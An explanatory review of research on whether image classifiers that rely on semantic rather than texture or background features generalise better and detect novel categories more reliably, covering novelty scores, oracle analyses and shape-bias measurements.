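# Semantic and low-level features in image classifiers: effects on generalisation and the detection of novel categories

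## What the hypothesis says and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "spider". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled example pictures. A useful classifier should recognise those categories in pictures it was not trained on, which researchers call generalisation, and give some sign when a picture shows an object that belongs to none of them. Ahmed and Courville (2019) proposed in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that a classifier will be better at both if it tells categories apart by what makes an object the thing it is, rather than by texture, colour or background.

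### From pixels to class probabilities

A picture enters the network as an array of numbers, usually three for each pixel. Successive layers of arithmetic transform the array, and the last layer but one puts out a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, written f(x) for a picture x. These are the picture's features. Researchers use the word both for the numbers and for the properties of the picture, such as furriness or roundness, that the numbers track. For each category k the final layer multiplies the features by a set of weights wₖ and adds a constant bₖ, which gives a raw score, the logit:

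zₖ = wₖ · f(x) + bₖ

The softmax function then turns the logits into class probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three categories and logits of 6, 2 and 1, for example, the leading category gets a probability of 97.6%.

Training adjusts the network's weights on labelled pictures to raise the probability it gives the correct category. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so two networks that give the same probabilities incur the same penalty, even if they use different features. A low training error therefore doesn't show which features a network uses. Neither does a low error on ordinary test pictures, because these come from the same source as the training pictures and share their accidental patterns.

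*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Three features separate the categories in both the training and the test pictures: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and the object's position, which happened to match the category. A classifier can pass the ordinary test using any of them. A standard fully connected network trained on the task used position, where most people would have used shape. Finding out which rule a classifier uses requires pictures in which the features no longer all match the category. For instance, if object sizes vary at random, counting white pixels stops working.

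### Semantic, low-level and nuisance features

A semantic feature is a property of an image that is relevant to the object's category in a given task. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) formally defines the category label as a function of semantic attributes. The other attributes, called covariate, can vary without changing the label. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) makes a similar distinction between factors that cause the label and factors that vary without causing it. Nuisance features are of the second kind. They are properties, such as the background, that may correlate with the category in the training images but do not define it.

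Low-level features are local or statistical properties of the pixels, such as texture, colour and compression artefacts. A low-level feature can also be semantic, because the term describes a property's scale rather than its relevance. Coat pattern, for example, is a texture that helps to tell a leopard from a lion. Texture is more often insufficient than irrelevant. Many kinds of animal have fur, so a classifier whose features record little else has captured one relevant property and missed the rest. "More semantic" features, in this sense, record more of the properties that determine the category and fewer of those that do not.

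Ahmed and Courville stress that detecting anomalies makes no clear sense until the task is specified, because the picture alone does not settle what counts as an anomaly. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly if the task is to classify scenes, because the arrangement of things in the room defines the scene. If the task is to recognise objects, the odd surroundings should not affect how the bed is classified. Ahmed and Courville also allow for degrees of anomaly: a liger, the offspring of a lion and a tiger, should get roughly equal probabilities from a classifier whose only categories are lion and tiger. Such intermediate cases are hard to collect, however, and their proposal concentrates on whole categories that are missing from the classifier's list.

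### Why one shift calls for robustness and the other for an alarm

Test images can differ from training images in two main ways. Under covariate shift, the images look different but the categories stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the probability p(y|x) of each label y for a given input x does not. Under semantic shift, the test images include novel categories. For example, a sign detector built for the European market may have no correct label for a Chinese traffic sign.

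Definitions of semantic shift vary a little. Hodge and colleagues also include changes in the definition of an existing label. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it through a change in the distribution of labels p(y), which taken literally would include a change in how common the known categories are. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a narrower meaning, the appearance of classes absent from training, and treats changes in label frequency separately. This narrower meaning is the relevant one for the 2019 hypothesis. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the field that tries to flag inputs unlike the training data. Novelty detection and open-set recognition are closely related fields that concentrate on novel categories, and open-set recognition also requires correct labels for the known ones. Ahmed and Courville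 call the semantic case "anomaly detection".

The two shifts call for opposite behaviour. A cat photographed with a different camera is still a cat, and the classifier should label it as one. For an object of a novel category, every label on the list is wrong, so more robustness cannot help and the classifier should flag the object as novel. Yang and colleagues observe that research has divided along this line, mostly using covariate shift to evaluate generalisation and trying to detect semantic shift. Ahmed and Courville go further, arguing that wanting an object recogniser to be less certain about a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting means wanting a biased recogniser.

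*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* argues that some applications also need an alarm for covariate shift. For example, a driving system may have been trained on every category on the road and still perform worse at night than its makers expect. If a detector uses the same alarm for covariate shift and novel categories, its operator can't tell whether the alarm means that the classifier's answers may be unreliable or that the object belongs to none of the known categories.

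### Novelty scores

A novelty score is a number computed from the trained classifier for each picture, and a picture counts as novel if its score is above a threshold. The table gives four scores that recur in this literature, written so that a higher value means "more novel". In the table, μₖ is the average feature vector of the training pictures in category k, and S is the covariance matrix of the features around those averages, pooled over all categories.

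| Score | Formula | Computed from |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | −maxₖ pₖ | class probabilities |
| Maximum logit | −maxₖ zₖ | logits |
| Energy | −log Σₖ exp(zₖ) | logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ) | features |

The standard measures of a score's quality are AUROC and average precision (AP). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the score ranks a random novel picture as more novel than a random known one, so chance is 50%. AP is the detector's precision averaged over its recall levels as the threshold loosens, Σₙ precisionₙ × (recallₙ − recallₙ₋₁). Its chance level is the share of novel pictures in the test.

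MSP, the oldest and simplest of the four scores, comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). It is based on the idea that a classifier's highest probability will be lower when none of its classes fits the input well. This probability is a misleading measure of confidence, because the exponential in the softmax inflates small differences between logits, but it can still be useful for ranking inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave the digit it ranked highest an average probability of 91%. Real digits tended to get even higher values, and MSP separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 90%.

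MSP is particularly weak when the list of categories is long. A familiar dog may resemble several breeds on the list, so the probability spreads over all of them and the low maximum wrongly suggests novelty. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit for this reason in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. The change made almost no difference on a classifier with ten categories (an average AUROC of 90.22% against 90.08%), but it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8% with the scene dataset Places365 as the known data. However, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a softmax score computed after dividing the logits by an adjustable constant, called the temperature, generally separates known from novel inputs better than the maximum logit does.

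The softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to each of the logits 6, 2 and 1 from the earlier example leaves the probabilities unchanged. The energy score, a smoothed version of the maximum logit, keeps the level. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows that the logarithm of the highest probability, the quantity MSP uses, equals the energy plus the maximum logit. For familiar pictures the energy tends to be low and the maximum logit high, so the two partly cancel in MSP. In the paper's example, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, is shown one CIFAR-10 picture and one photograph of a house number. The highest probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart. Across six sets of unfamiliar pictures, however, the energy score raised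 the average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it did worse than MSP on two of the six.

The Mahalanobis distance score does not use the classifier's final layer. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) models the features of each known category as a Gaussian distribution and measures how far a new picture's features lie from the nearest one. The matrix S⁻¹ scales the distance so that a deviation counts for less in directions where the features vary widely. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the novel data, this distance alone reached an AUROC of 93.92%, compared with 89.88% for MSP. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version without category information works almost as well, which suggests that the score does not depend on how confident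 the classifier is in its label.

These comparisons mostly use noise or pictures from other datasets, which differ from the known pictures in appearance as well as in category, so they do not show which score best detects a difference in category alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) identifies a more basic limit. Scores of this kind measure whether the features are atypical or the prediction is unconfident, and neither is the same as the input being novel. All four scores are functions of the features f(x), so a novel object and a known one that produce the same features get the same score, whatever the formula.

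### The hypothesis and its four claims

Ahmed and Courville's motivating example, which they call contrived, shows how that can happen. Suppose that only one of the animals in the training and test pictures is furry. The classifier can then identify that animal by its fur texture, without using its shape, and still do well on the test. If it is then shown a new furry animal with a quite different shape, its features will respond to the fur, and it will confidently classify the new animal as the familiar one instead of detecting that it is novel. Ahmed and Courville hypothesise that features oriented towards semantic properties would improve the detection of novel categories, and they expected such features to improve generalisation too. To encourage these features, they gave the classifier an auxiliary task, which is a second training objective that uses the same features.

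Ahmed and Courville's practical examples all involve an object from a category that the classifier was not trained on. Naturalists upload photographs to identification services such as iNaturalist, and a species that nobody has recorded should prompt a request for an expert, not a match with the nearest known species. Camera traps could similarly warn caretakers of an invasive species. A diagnostic tool for chest X-rays should flag a pathology that is new to it, and microbiology laboratories want to identify new strains quickly. A self-driving car might mistake an unfamiliar kind of vehicle for a familiar one and misjudge how it will move. Novel objects are rare in all these settings, and Ahmed and Courville assume that no examples of them are available beforehand. The features used to detect them must therefore come from training on the known categories.

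Taken as a whole, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because a disappointing result can be blamed on any of several links. It becomes testable as four claims, each of which can fail while others hold:

1. The intervention (an auxiliary task, say, or altered training pictures) makes the classifier's features more semantic.
2. Detection of novel categories improves.
3. Generalisation improves.
4. The change in the features is what causes both improvements.

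Whether a network's features are semantic must be measured separately from how well the network detects novel categories. Ahmed and Courville chose auxiliary tasks that, in earlier work, had produced features from which a linear classifier could identify the object's category. They also remark that success at detection offers "an indirect view of semanticity" in a network. If detection were the only evidence that features are semantic, the claim that semantic features improve detection would be circular, because no result could contradict it.

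Improved detection is the easiest of the four to check if the test pictures differ from the known ones in category but not in camera, background or style. To meet this condition, Ahmed and Courville withheld one category of a dataset from training and used it as the novel one.

Whether more semantic features improve generalisation depends largely on which pictures the test uses. The furry-animal example counts against the claim in one respect, because the classifier that relies on fur already does well on the ordinary test, so better features would have little left to improve. Their advantage should appear under covariate shift, or where the training pictures are too few or too varied for a shortcut to work reliably. More semantic features therefore may not raise ordinary test accuracy, which Ahmed and Courville measured, and a rise in that accuracy is not good evidence of such features.

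The causal claim is the hardest to establish. An auxiliary task may also reduce overfitting in general, and a more accurate classifier may detect novelty better for reasons unrelated to what its features represent. Detection and accuracy would then improve together, and the features might become more semantic without contributing to either improvement. Separating these possibilities requires comparing classifiers with equal accuracy but different features, or changing either the features or the accuracy while holding the other fixed.

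## Why semantic features should help, and why they may not be enough

We can explain the reasoning behind the hypothesis with a two-feature model, in which two classifiers with the same training error behave very differently on new pictures.

### A model with two features

Suppose that a classifier has to tell trucks, labelled +1, from cars, labelled −1. The semantic feature s describes the vehicle's shape and equals 1 for trucks and −1 for cars. The background feature n equals 1 for a building site and −1 for a city street. In the training pictures every truck stands on a building site and every car on a street. With two categories a single logit is enough:

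z = a·s + b·n, with p(truck) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The classifier's confidence is its maximum softmax probability, the larger of p(truck) and 1 − p(truck). Because s and n always agree in training, the training loss depends only on the sum a + b. A "background classifier" with a = 2 and b = 3 therefore has the same training loss as a "shape classifier" with a = 5 and b = 0.

| Picture | s | n | Background classifier (a = 2, b = 3) | Shape classifier (a = 5, b = 0) |
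|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on a building site | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Truck on a street | 1 | −1 | 0.731, labelled "car" | 0.993 |
| Tent on a building site | 0 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.5 |
| Shipping container on a building site | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The tent is a novel object shaped like neither a truck nor a car. A novelty score only has to rank pictures, so the background classifier's confidence of 0.953 for the tent need not be a failure, since it is still below 0.993. But the same classifier gives the truck on the street a confidence of 0.731, so it ranks a known object as more novel than the tent. The shape classifier labels that truck correctly and gives the tent 0.5, the lowest confidence possible with two categories. Using shape instead of background corrects both the truck's label and the novelty ranking, which is the basic reason to expect generalisation and detection to improve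 together.

Ordinary training does not favour the repair, because the standard penalty on large weights, proportional to a² + b², is lower for the background classifier (13 against 25). Not every test would reveal the problem. If the tent stood on a beach, with n = 0, the background classifier would also give it 0.5.

### Features that suffice for the labels

The shipping container in the last row is a counterexample to the argument. It has the boxy shape that separates trucks from cars, so s = 1, and both classifiers are as confident about it as about a real truck. Shape is a good semantic feature here, and the shape classifier ignores the background, but it still fails because the container shares the one property it relies on.

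Wheels would expose the container. Let t equal 1 for an object with wheels and −1 for an object without them, and add a term c·t to the logit. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so the new term adds c to the logit of every training picture, making the classifier more confident about trucks and less confident about cars. With equal numbers of each, the average loss is

½ log(1 + exp(−5 − c)) + ½ log(1 + exp(−5 + c))

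which is smallest at c = 0. Training gives wheels no weight, and it gives the earlier layers of the network no signal to detect wheels in the first place.

A set of features is sufficient for the labels if it predicts them as well as the whole image does, that is, if p(y|f(x)) = p(y|x). A richer semantic description also includes properties, such as wheels, that the known categories share and other objects lack. It can contain far more information than a sufficient set needs. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, points out that naming one of k categories takes only about log₂ k bits, which is one bit for cars and trucks and ten bits for a thousand categories. Garrepalli therefore expects a classifier to discard whatever the labels do not require.

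*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a version of this for an idealised case. If a network compresses its features to the minimum that the labels require, those features contain no information about properties that are independent of the category and constant throughout training. The theorem concerns properties of the imaging domain, such as the type of scanner, but the same reasoning applies to wheels in the example above. The paper acknowledges that real networks may not compress so completely. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports a partial collapse in practice, after further training DINOv2, a network that had learned rich features from varied pictures, on labelled pictures from a single domain. The features came to occupy fewer independent directions, and the share of unfamiliar inputs that passed as familiar rose overall.

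### The misspecification argument

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole practice of detecting novelty with a classifier trained only on known categories. They argue that training does not require such a classifier to learn what separates those categories from everything else, so its features may not capture the difference, even when it is obvious to a person. They make this argument in *Position* and at greater length in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

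In Li and colleagues' simplest demonstration, a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, was trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and reached 95% accuracy on those three categories. Its features for dogs, which it had not been trained on, overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The task had not required the network to tell cats from dogs. In a second demonstration, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence as it gave real trucks. Li and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, and both use very few categories. Training on more categories should force a network to learn more.

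Detection can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the score does not use it. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of known and novel pictures, then tested it on other pictures of both kinds. A real detector has no novel pictures to learn from, so the oracle's performance indicates how well any score based on those features could do. The features came from four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate known pictures from the novel ones in ImageNet-OOD, which come from ImageNet categories outside the 1,000. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might extract more information from the same features.

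Garrepalli had earlier used a non-linear oracle, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, on smaller datasets. Six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10 and 80 of the 100 in the similar CIFAR-100 dataset were known, and the rest were novel. Garrepalli trained another oracle on features from a network that had learned all the categories, to estimate the best the architecture could achieve. Garrepalli also trained a variant of each network to reconstruct the picture from its features as well as classify it. The table gives the AUROC in each case.

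| Detector | CIFAR-10, classification only | CIFAR-10, with reconstruction | CIFAR-100, classification only | CIFAR-100, with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 77.6% | 78.7% | 71.7% | 72.4% |
| Oracle on the same features | 90.5% | 98.3% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Oracle, network also trained on the novel categories | 98.7% | 99.7% | 80.9% | 84.5% |

On CIFAR-10 with classification only, the maximum logit fell 13 points short of what the features could support, and the features fell another 8 points short of those from a network trained on every category. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the two sets of features was only 2 points. This smaller gap fits the idea that 80 categories require a fuller description than six do, but even the best oracle did poorly on CIFAR-100, which left little room for a gap.

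Reconstruction raised the oracle's AUROC on CIFAR-10 by almost 8 points, but raised the maximum logit's by only one, which is within the margin of error. The features contained much more information about novelty, but this hardly improved detection with the maximum logit. Reconstruction trains a network to preserve everything in the picture, including the background, so this was not a test of semantic features in particular. It does suggest that richer features may be of little use unless the novelty score responds to them.

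A distance score depends on every feature, which causes a different problem. Suppose wheels are one of 500 independent features, and novel objects differ from known ones by four standard deviations on that feature but not at all on the other 499. A distance based on wheels alone would have an AUROC of about 99.5%. Including all 500 features would lower it to about 64%, because the other 499 add random variation.

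Li and colleagues looked for this effect using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which features vary most. They applied it to the known and novel features together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a newer type of network than convolutional ones, it closed nearly all of the gap between the distance score and the oracle. But the 32 directions that helped one transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting pictures of textures and of plants and animals. Without examples of the novel categories, there is no obvious way to choose the directions.

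Even with semantic features, confidence-based scores also flag known objects as novel when they resemble more than one category. A pickup is halfway between a car and a truck in shape, so it has s = 0 and the shape classifier gives it the same 0.5 as the tent. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several of its categories, and confidence-based scores separated these known pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

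Li and colleagues also argue that the usual remedies do not solve the problem. One remedy is to add an "anything else" category and train the network on examples of it. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another remedy is to measure the uncertainty in the network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, whether or not novel objects exist, and detection in their experiment got worse as it shrank. They also find that larger networks and training on outliers are not enough.

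*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds directly to the argument and describes the two positions as complementary. Balachandran attributes some apparent failures of detection to faulty tests. On a benchmark of document images, one detector had an AUROC of 32.6% for memos, far below chance, because the network had been trained on memos and the detector rightly treated them as familiar. Retraining the network without memos raised the figure to 91.1%. But the gap that Li and colleagues describe remained. Across 19 corrected settings covering documents, text and photographs, a classifier given labelled examples of the novel category reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. This classifier used measurements of how the network responded when parts of it were switched off, so the comparison with Li and colleagues' oracle is loose.

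In the corrected document tests, the plain Mahalanobis distance still scored 86% to 94% for four withheld categories. A network can evidently learn much of a distinction even when its training does not require it.

### Detecting what is missing

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that detectors based on logits succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. The features with positive weights in a category's logit mostly respond to something typical of that category. A novel object activates fewer of them, so even its highest logit is low. This is why the tent is easy to detect and the container is not.

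Counts of active features support this. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 categories, about ten features exceeded an activation of 1 for the average known picture, compared with six for the average novel one. Dietterich and Guyer then tested whether the missing features belonged to the object or to its background. They trained a classifier on eight categories of PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks each object's outline, and blurred the object but not the rest of the picture. Any feature whose activation fell must have been responding to the object. In the novel picture with the lowest maximum logit, weaker activation of object features with positive weights lowered the logit by 6.2, while all other features together lowered it by 1.3. Object features with positive weights also accounted for nearly all the variation in novelty score across 857 novel pictures. Because blurring leaves an object's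 outline visible, the method can miss features that respond only to the outline.

Dietterich and Guyer drew three predictions from the hypothesis, and their experiments supported all of them:

- The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, because it uses only the features relevant to each category. With four CIFAR-10 categories as the novel ones, the AUROCs were 88.3% and 59.7%. The distance had done much better against house numbers, which differ in more than category.
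- Hiding a known object should make it look novel. Blurring the known objects in PASCAL VOC lowered the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%.
- Training on additional categories should help, because it produces more informative features. With ten known CIFAR-100 categories and ten novel ones, adding the other 80 to training raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score used only the logits of the original ten.

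The third result is the most relevant to semantic features. Many features became more specialised under the longer list, and more of them were active on only a small share of the known pictures. The toy model shows why this could help. Suppose trucks differ from cars in five parts, such as the cab and the cargo bed. A classifier that uses only one part, with a weight of 5, gives a confidence of 0.993 to any novel object that has that part. If it uses all five with a weight of 1 each, it is just as confident about real trucks, but a novel object with one of the parts and no trace of the others gets only 0.731. The extra parts are not needed to predict the labels, but they help with detection. A classifier can therefore improve at detection without learning anything like wheels, by relying on more of the features that already separate its categories.

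The longer list also meant nine times as much training data, and the added categories probably included close relatives of the novel ones. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, training separate networks on photographs of birds or insects labelled at different levels of the biological classification, from species up to broader groups. Finer labels improved the detection of novel categories, even those only distantly related to the known ones. The additional photographs in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

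Novel species closely related to known ones remained difficult to detect. Such a species may have nearly all the features of a known one, and the network then confidently misclassifies it, which Lang and colleagues call the familiarity trap. Training networks to predict the broader groups along with the species had little effect on these cases. Penalising features that could be used to predict the broader group did help, although AUROC rose by at most 2% in relative terms. The features that related species share are semantic by any reasonable definition, yet suppressing them helped here. Detecting a near relative seems to depend on whether the features are specific enough to distinguish it from the known species.

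Dietterich and Guyer think that detecting novelty by the absence of familiar features may be unavoidable when a model learns from data without novel categories. This method fails, for example, when a novel object appears beside a familiar one, because the familiar object produces a high logit and the novel one goes unnoticed. They suggest training a separate detector to find any interesting-looking content in a picture. If a region it picks out activates few familiar features, that region would probably contain something new.

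### Which versions of the hypothesis survive

The strongest version of the case for semantic features is that features sufficient for predicting the labels are also sufficient for detecting novelty. This is false whether or not the features are semantic, but a weaker version is still plausible. If a classifier mistakes a novel object for a known one because they share a background or texture, making it rely on semantic features instead should remove the error, provided that the novel object lacks the known object's semantic features. The misspecification argument does not contradict this, because it concerns distinctions that the features never captured.

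A more ambitious version of the claim is that learning semantic features beyond those the labels require improves detection further. The misspecification argument partly supports Ahmed and Courville here, because an auxiliary task might lead a network to learn about wheels when the labels alone would not. But the task would have to produce features that distinguish the novel objects in question, and the novelty score would have to respond to those features. In Garrepalli's reconstruction experiment, the maximum logit barely responded to them.

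No auxiliary task can be right for every kind of novelty. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better than chance performance without assumptions about which novel inputs matter. Li and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model that accurately learned how common each breed is would typically treat a dog as 100 times more unusual than a cat, which is useless for detecting other species. For that purpose, the features should record that an animal is a dog but not its breed. A test of the hypothesis therefore has to specify which kind of novel category it concerns.

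## Measuring which features a classifier relies on

Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of semantic features that is independent of detection, as an experiment by Ahmed and Courville shows. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures with a randomly placed square near the centre masked out. Test accuracy rose slightly, from 96.03% to 96.27%, but average precision at detecting a withheld category fell from 34.92% to 34.41%. They suggested that masking might have made the features less semantic, but their only evidence was the poorer detection. The fall was also smaller than the standard deviation between training runs with masking (0.74 points), so it may have been due to chance.

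Test accuracy cannot serve as the measure either, because a network can evidently recognise most ImageNet pictures without registering overall shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports results for BagNets, which add up evidence from small patches of a picture and cannot use the way the patches are arranged. With patches 9 pixels wide, in pictures 224 pixels wide, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. With patches 33 pixels wide it reached 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18.

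### Cue-conflict pictures and shape bias

One way to find out which of two features a classifier uses is to test it on images where the two features indicate different categories. Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. The animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, many of the texture pictures showed several of the same object together, such as bottles side by side.

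Style transfer then combined object pictures with texture pictures to produce 1,280 cue-conflict pictures. The technique adjusts a picture's pixels step by step until a network's responses to it match its responses to the object picture in layout and its responses to the texture picture in local statistics. The four networks in the study had classified all the source pictures correctly, so a network that ignored the cat's shape in a cue-conflict picture could still recognise the cat in the original.

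Shape bias is calculated from the pictures for which the classifier names either of the two categories:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network assigns 12 of 100 cue-conflict pictures to their shape category, 48 to their texture category and 40 to some other category, its shape bias is 12 / (12 + 48) = 20%. The calculation leaves out the 40 other answers.

Ten people who saw the pictures briefly had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks, all designed between 2012 and 2015, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). These figures made "texture bias" a standard description of convolutional networks, but they were measured on particular networks with particular training. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that AlexNet and ResNet-50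 can learn to classify by shape at least as accurately as by texture when the labels depend on shape. Their cleanest test used large letters made up of small copies of a different letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. They also raised the shape bias of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 62.2% by cropping the training pictures less severely, varying their colour, adding blur and noise, and training for longer. Training on stylised pictures also raises shape bias.

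Because the formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, shape bias can rise without the network recognising more shapes. This matters for the 2019 hypothesis because the main auxiliary task in Ahmed and Courville's experiments was rotation prediction, in which a network predicts whether a picture is rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on this task alone, froze its convolutional layers and trained a new final layer to name ImageNet categories. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on the category labels throughout.

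Most of that increase came from a fall in texture answers. The share of pictures that the network assigned to the shape category rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%, while the share it assigned to the texture category fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. The fall in texture answers would have raised the shape bias to 31.2% even if the shape answers had not changed. Rotation training made this network worse at recognising textures and hardly better at recognising shapes. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet classification was also much lower, at 44.4% against 75.8%. With AlexNet, the shape answers did rise noticeably, from 17.5% to 21.6%. Ahmed and Courville trained their networks on both tasks together, so the result may not carry over to them, but it is a good reason to report the two shares as well as the shape bias.

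### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the cue-conflict test on several grounds. Style transfer does not isolate texture, because it also transfers colour and pieces of contour. It applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up local evidence receives more evidence for texture than for shape. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have steered them towards shape.

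They also object more generally to the forced choice. A classifier may follow texture when the two cues conflict because the texture is more conspicuous in those pictures, so the result does not show that it depends on texture in ordinary photographs. A test with two options also leaves out colour.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They selected 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and altered them in four ways. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape, the form of an object's parts. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task as the networks,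 seeing only one version of each photograph and choosing from category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Classifier | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
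| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent convolutional network) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional network) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP (vision transformer trained on captioned pictures) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about four fifths of its accuracy without fine texture, but little more than a quarter when the 6×6 shuffle broke up the parts of objects. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict results may have reflected this instead of a preference for texture. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much of its accuracy after the shuffle, but EfficientNet depended as much on local shape as the ResNet-50 with basic training. CLIP came closest to people on every alteration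 except the removal of colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable than the comparison between networks, because the alterations differ in strength. In the paper's measurements on ImageNet photographs, the smoothing filter preserved about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6×6 shuffle preserved only about 18% of the shape signal. Some of the larger loss under shuffling may therefore come from the stronger alteration. Shuffling also adds sharp edges between the pieces, which ordinary photographs don't contain. Comparing networks under the same alteration avoids most of this problem, though the paper notes that some modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble the test. The claim that newer networks depend less on local shape is therefore better supported than the claim that older ones depend on local shape more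 than on texture.

The two papers' findings also conflict less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues count a row of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count a single bottle neck as local shape. Both found that the older networks depended heavily on local detail and comparatively little on how the parts of an object fit together. The basic ResNet-50 lost only 17% of its accuracy when the global arrangement was scrambled with a 3×3 grid.

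Suppression can also miss a classifier's reliance on a cue when two cues are each enough for the correct answer. The background classifier in the earlier model of cars and trucks had the logit 2s + 3n, where s stands for shape and n for background. For a truck on a building site, removing the background (n = 0) leaves a logit of 2, and removing the shape (s = 0) leaves a logit of 3. The label is correct in both cases, so neither change lowers accuracy, although the classifier uses both cues. A conflict test reveals the reliance on background that suppression misses, because a truck in a city street gets a logit of −1 and the classifier labels it a car.

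Removing two cues together reduces the problem. Burgert and colleagues did this in an additional experiment, and accuracy was highest with only shape remaining, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour. But neither they nor Geirhos and colleagues tested backgrounds as a separate cue, although these are one of the main nuisance features in the 2019 hypothesis.

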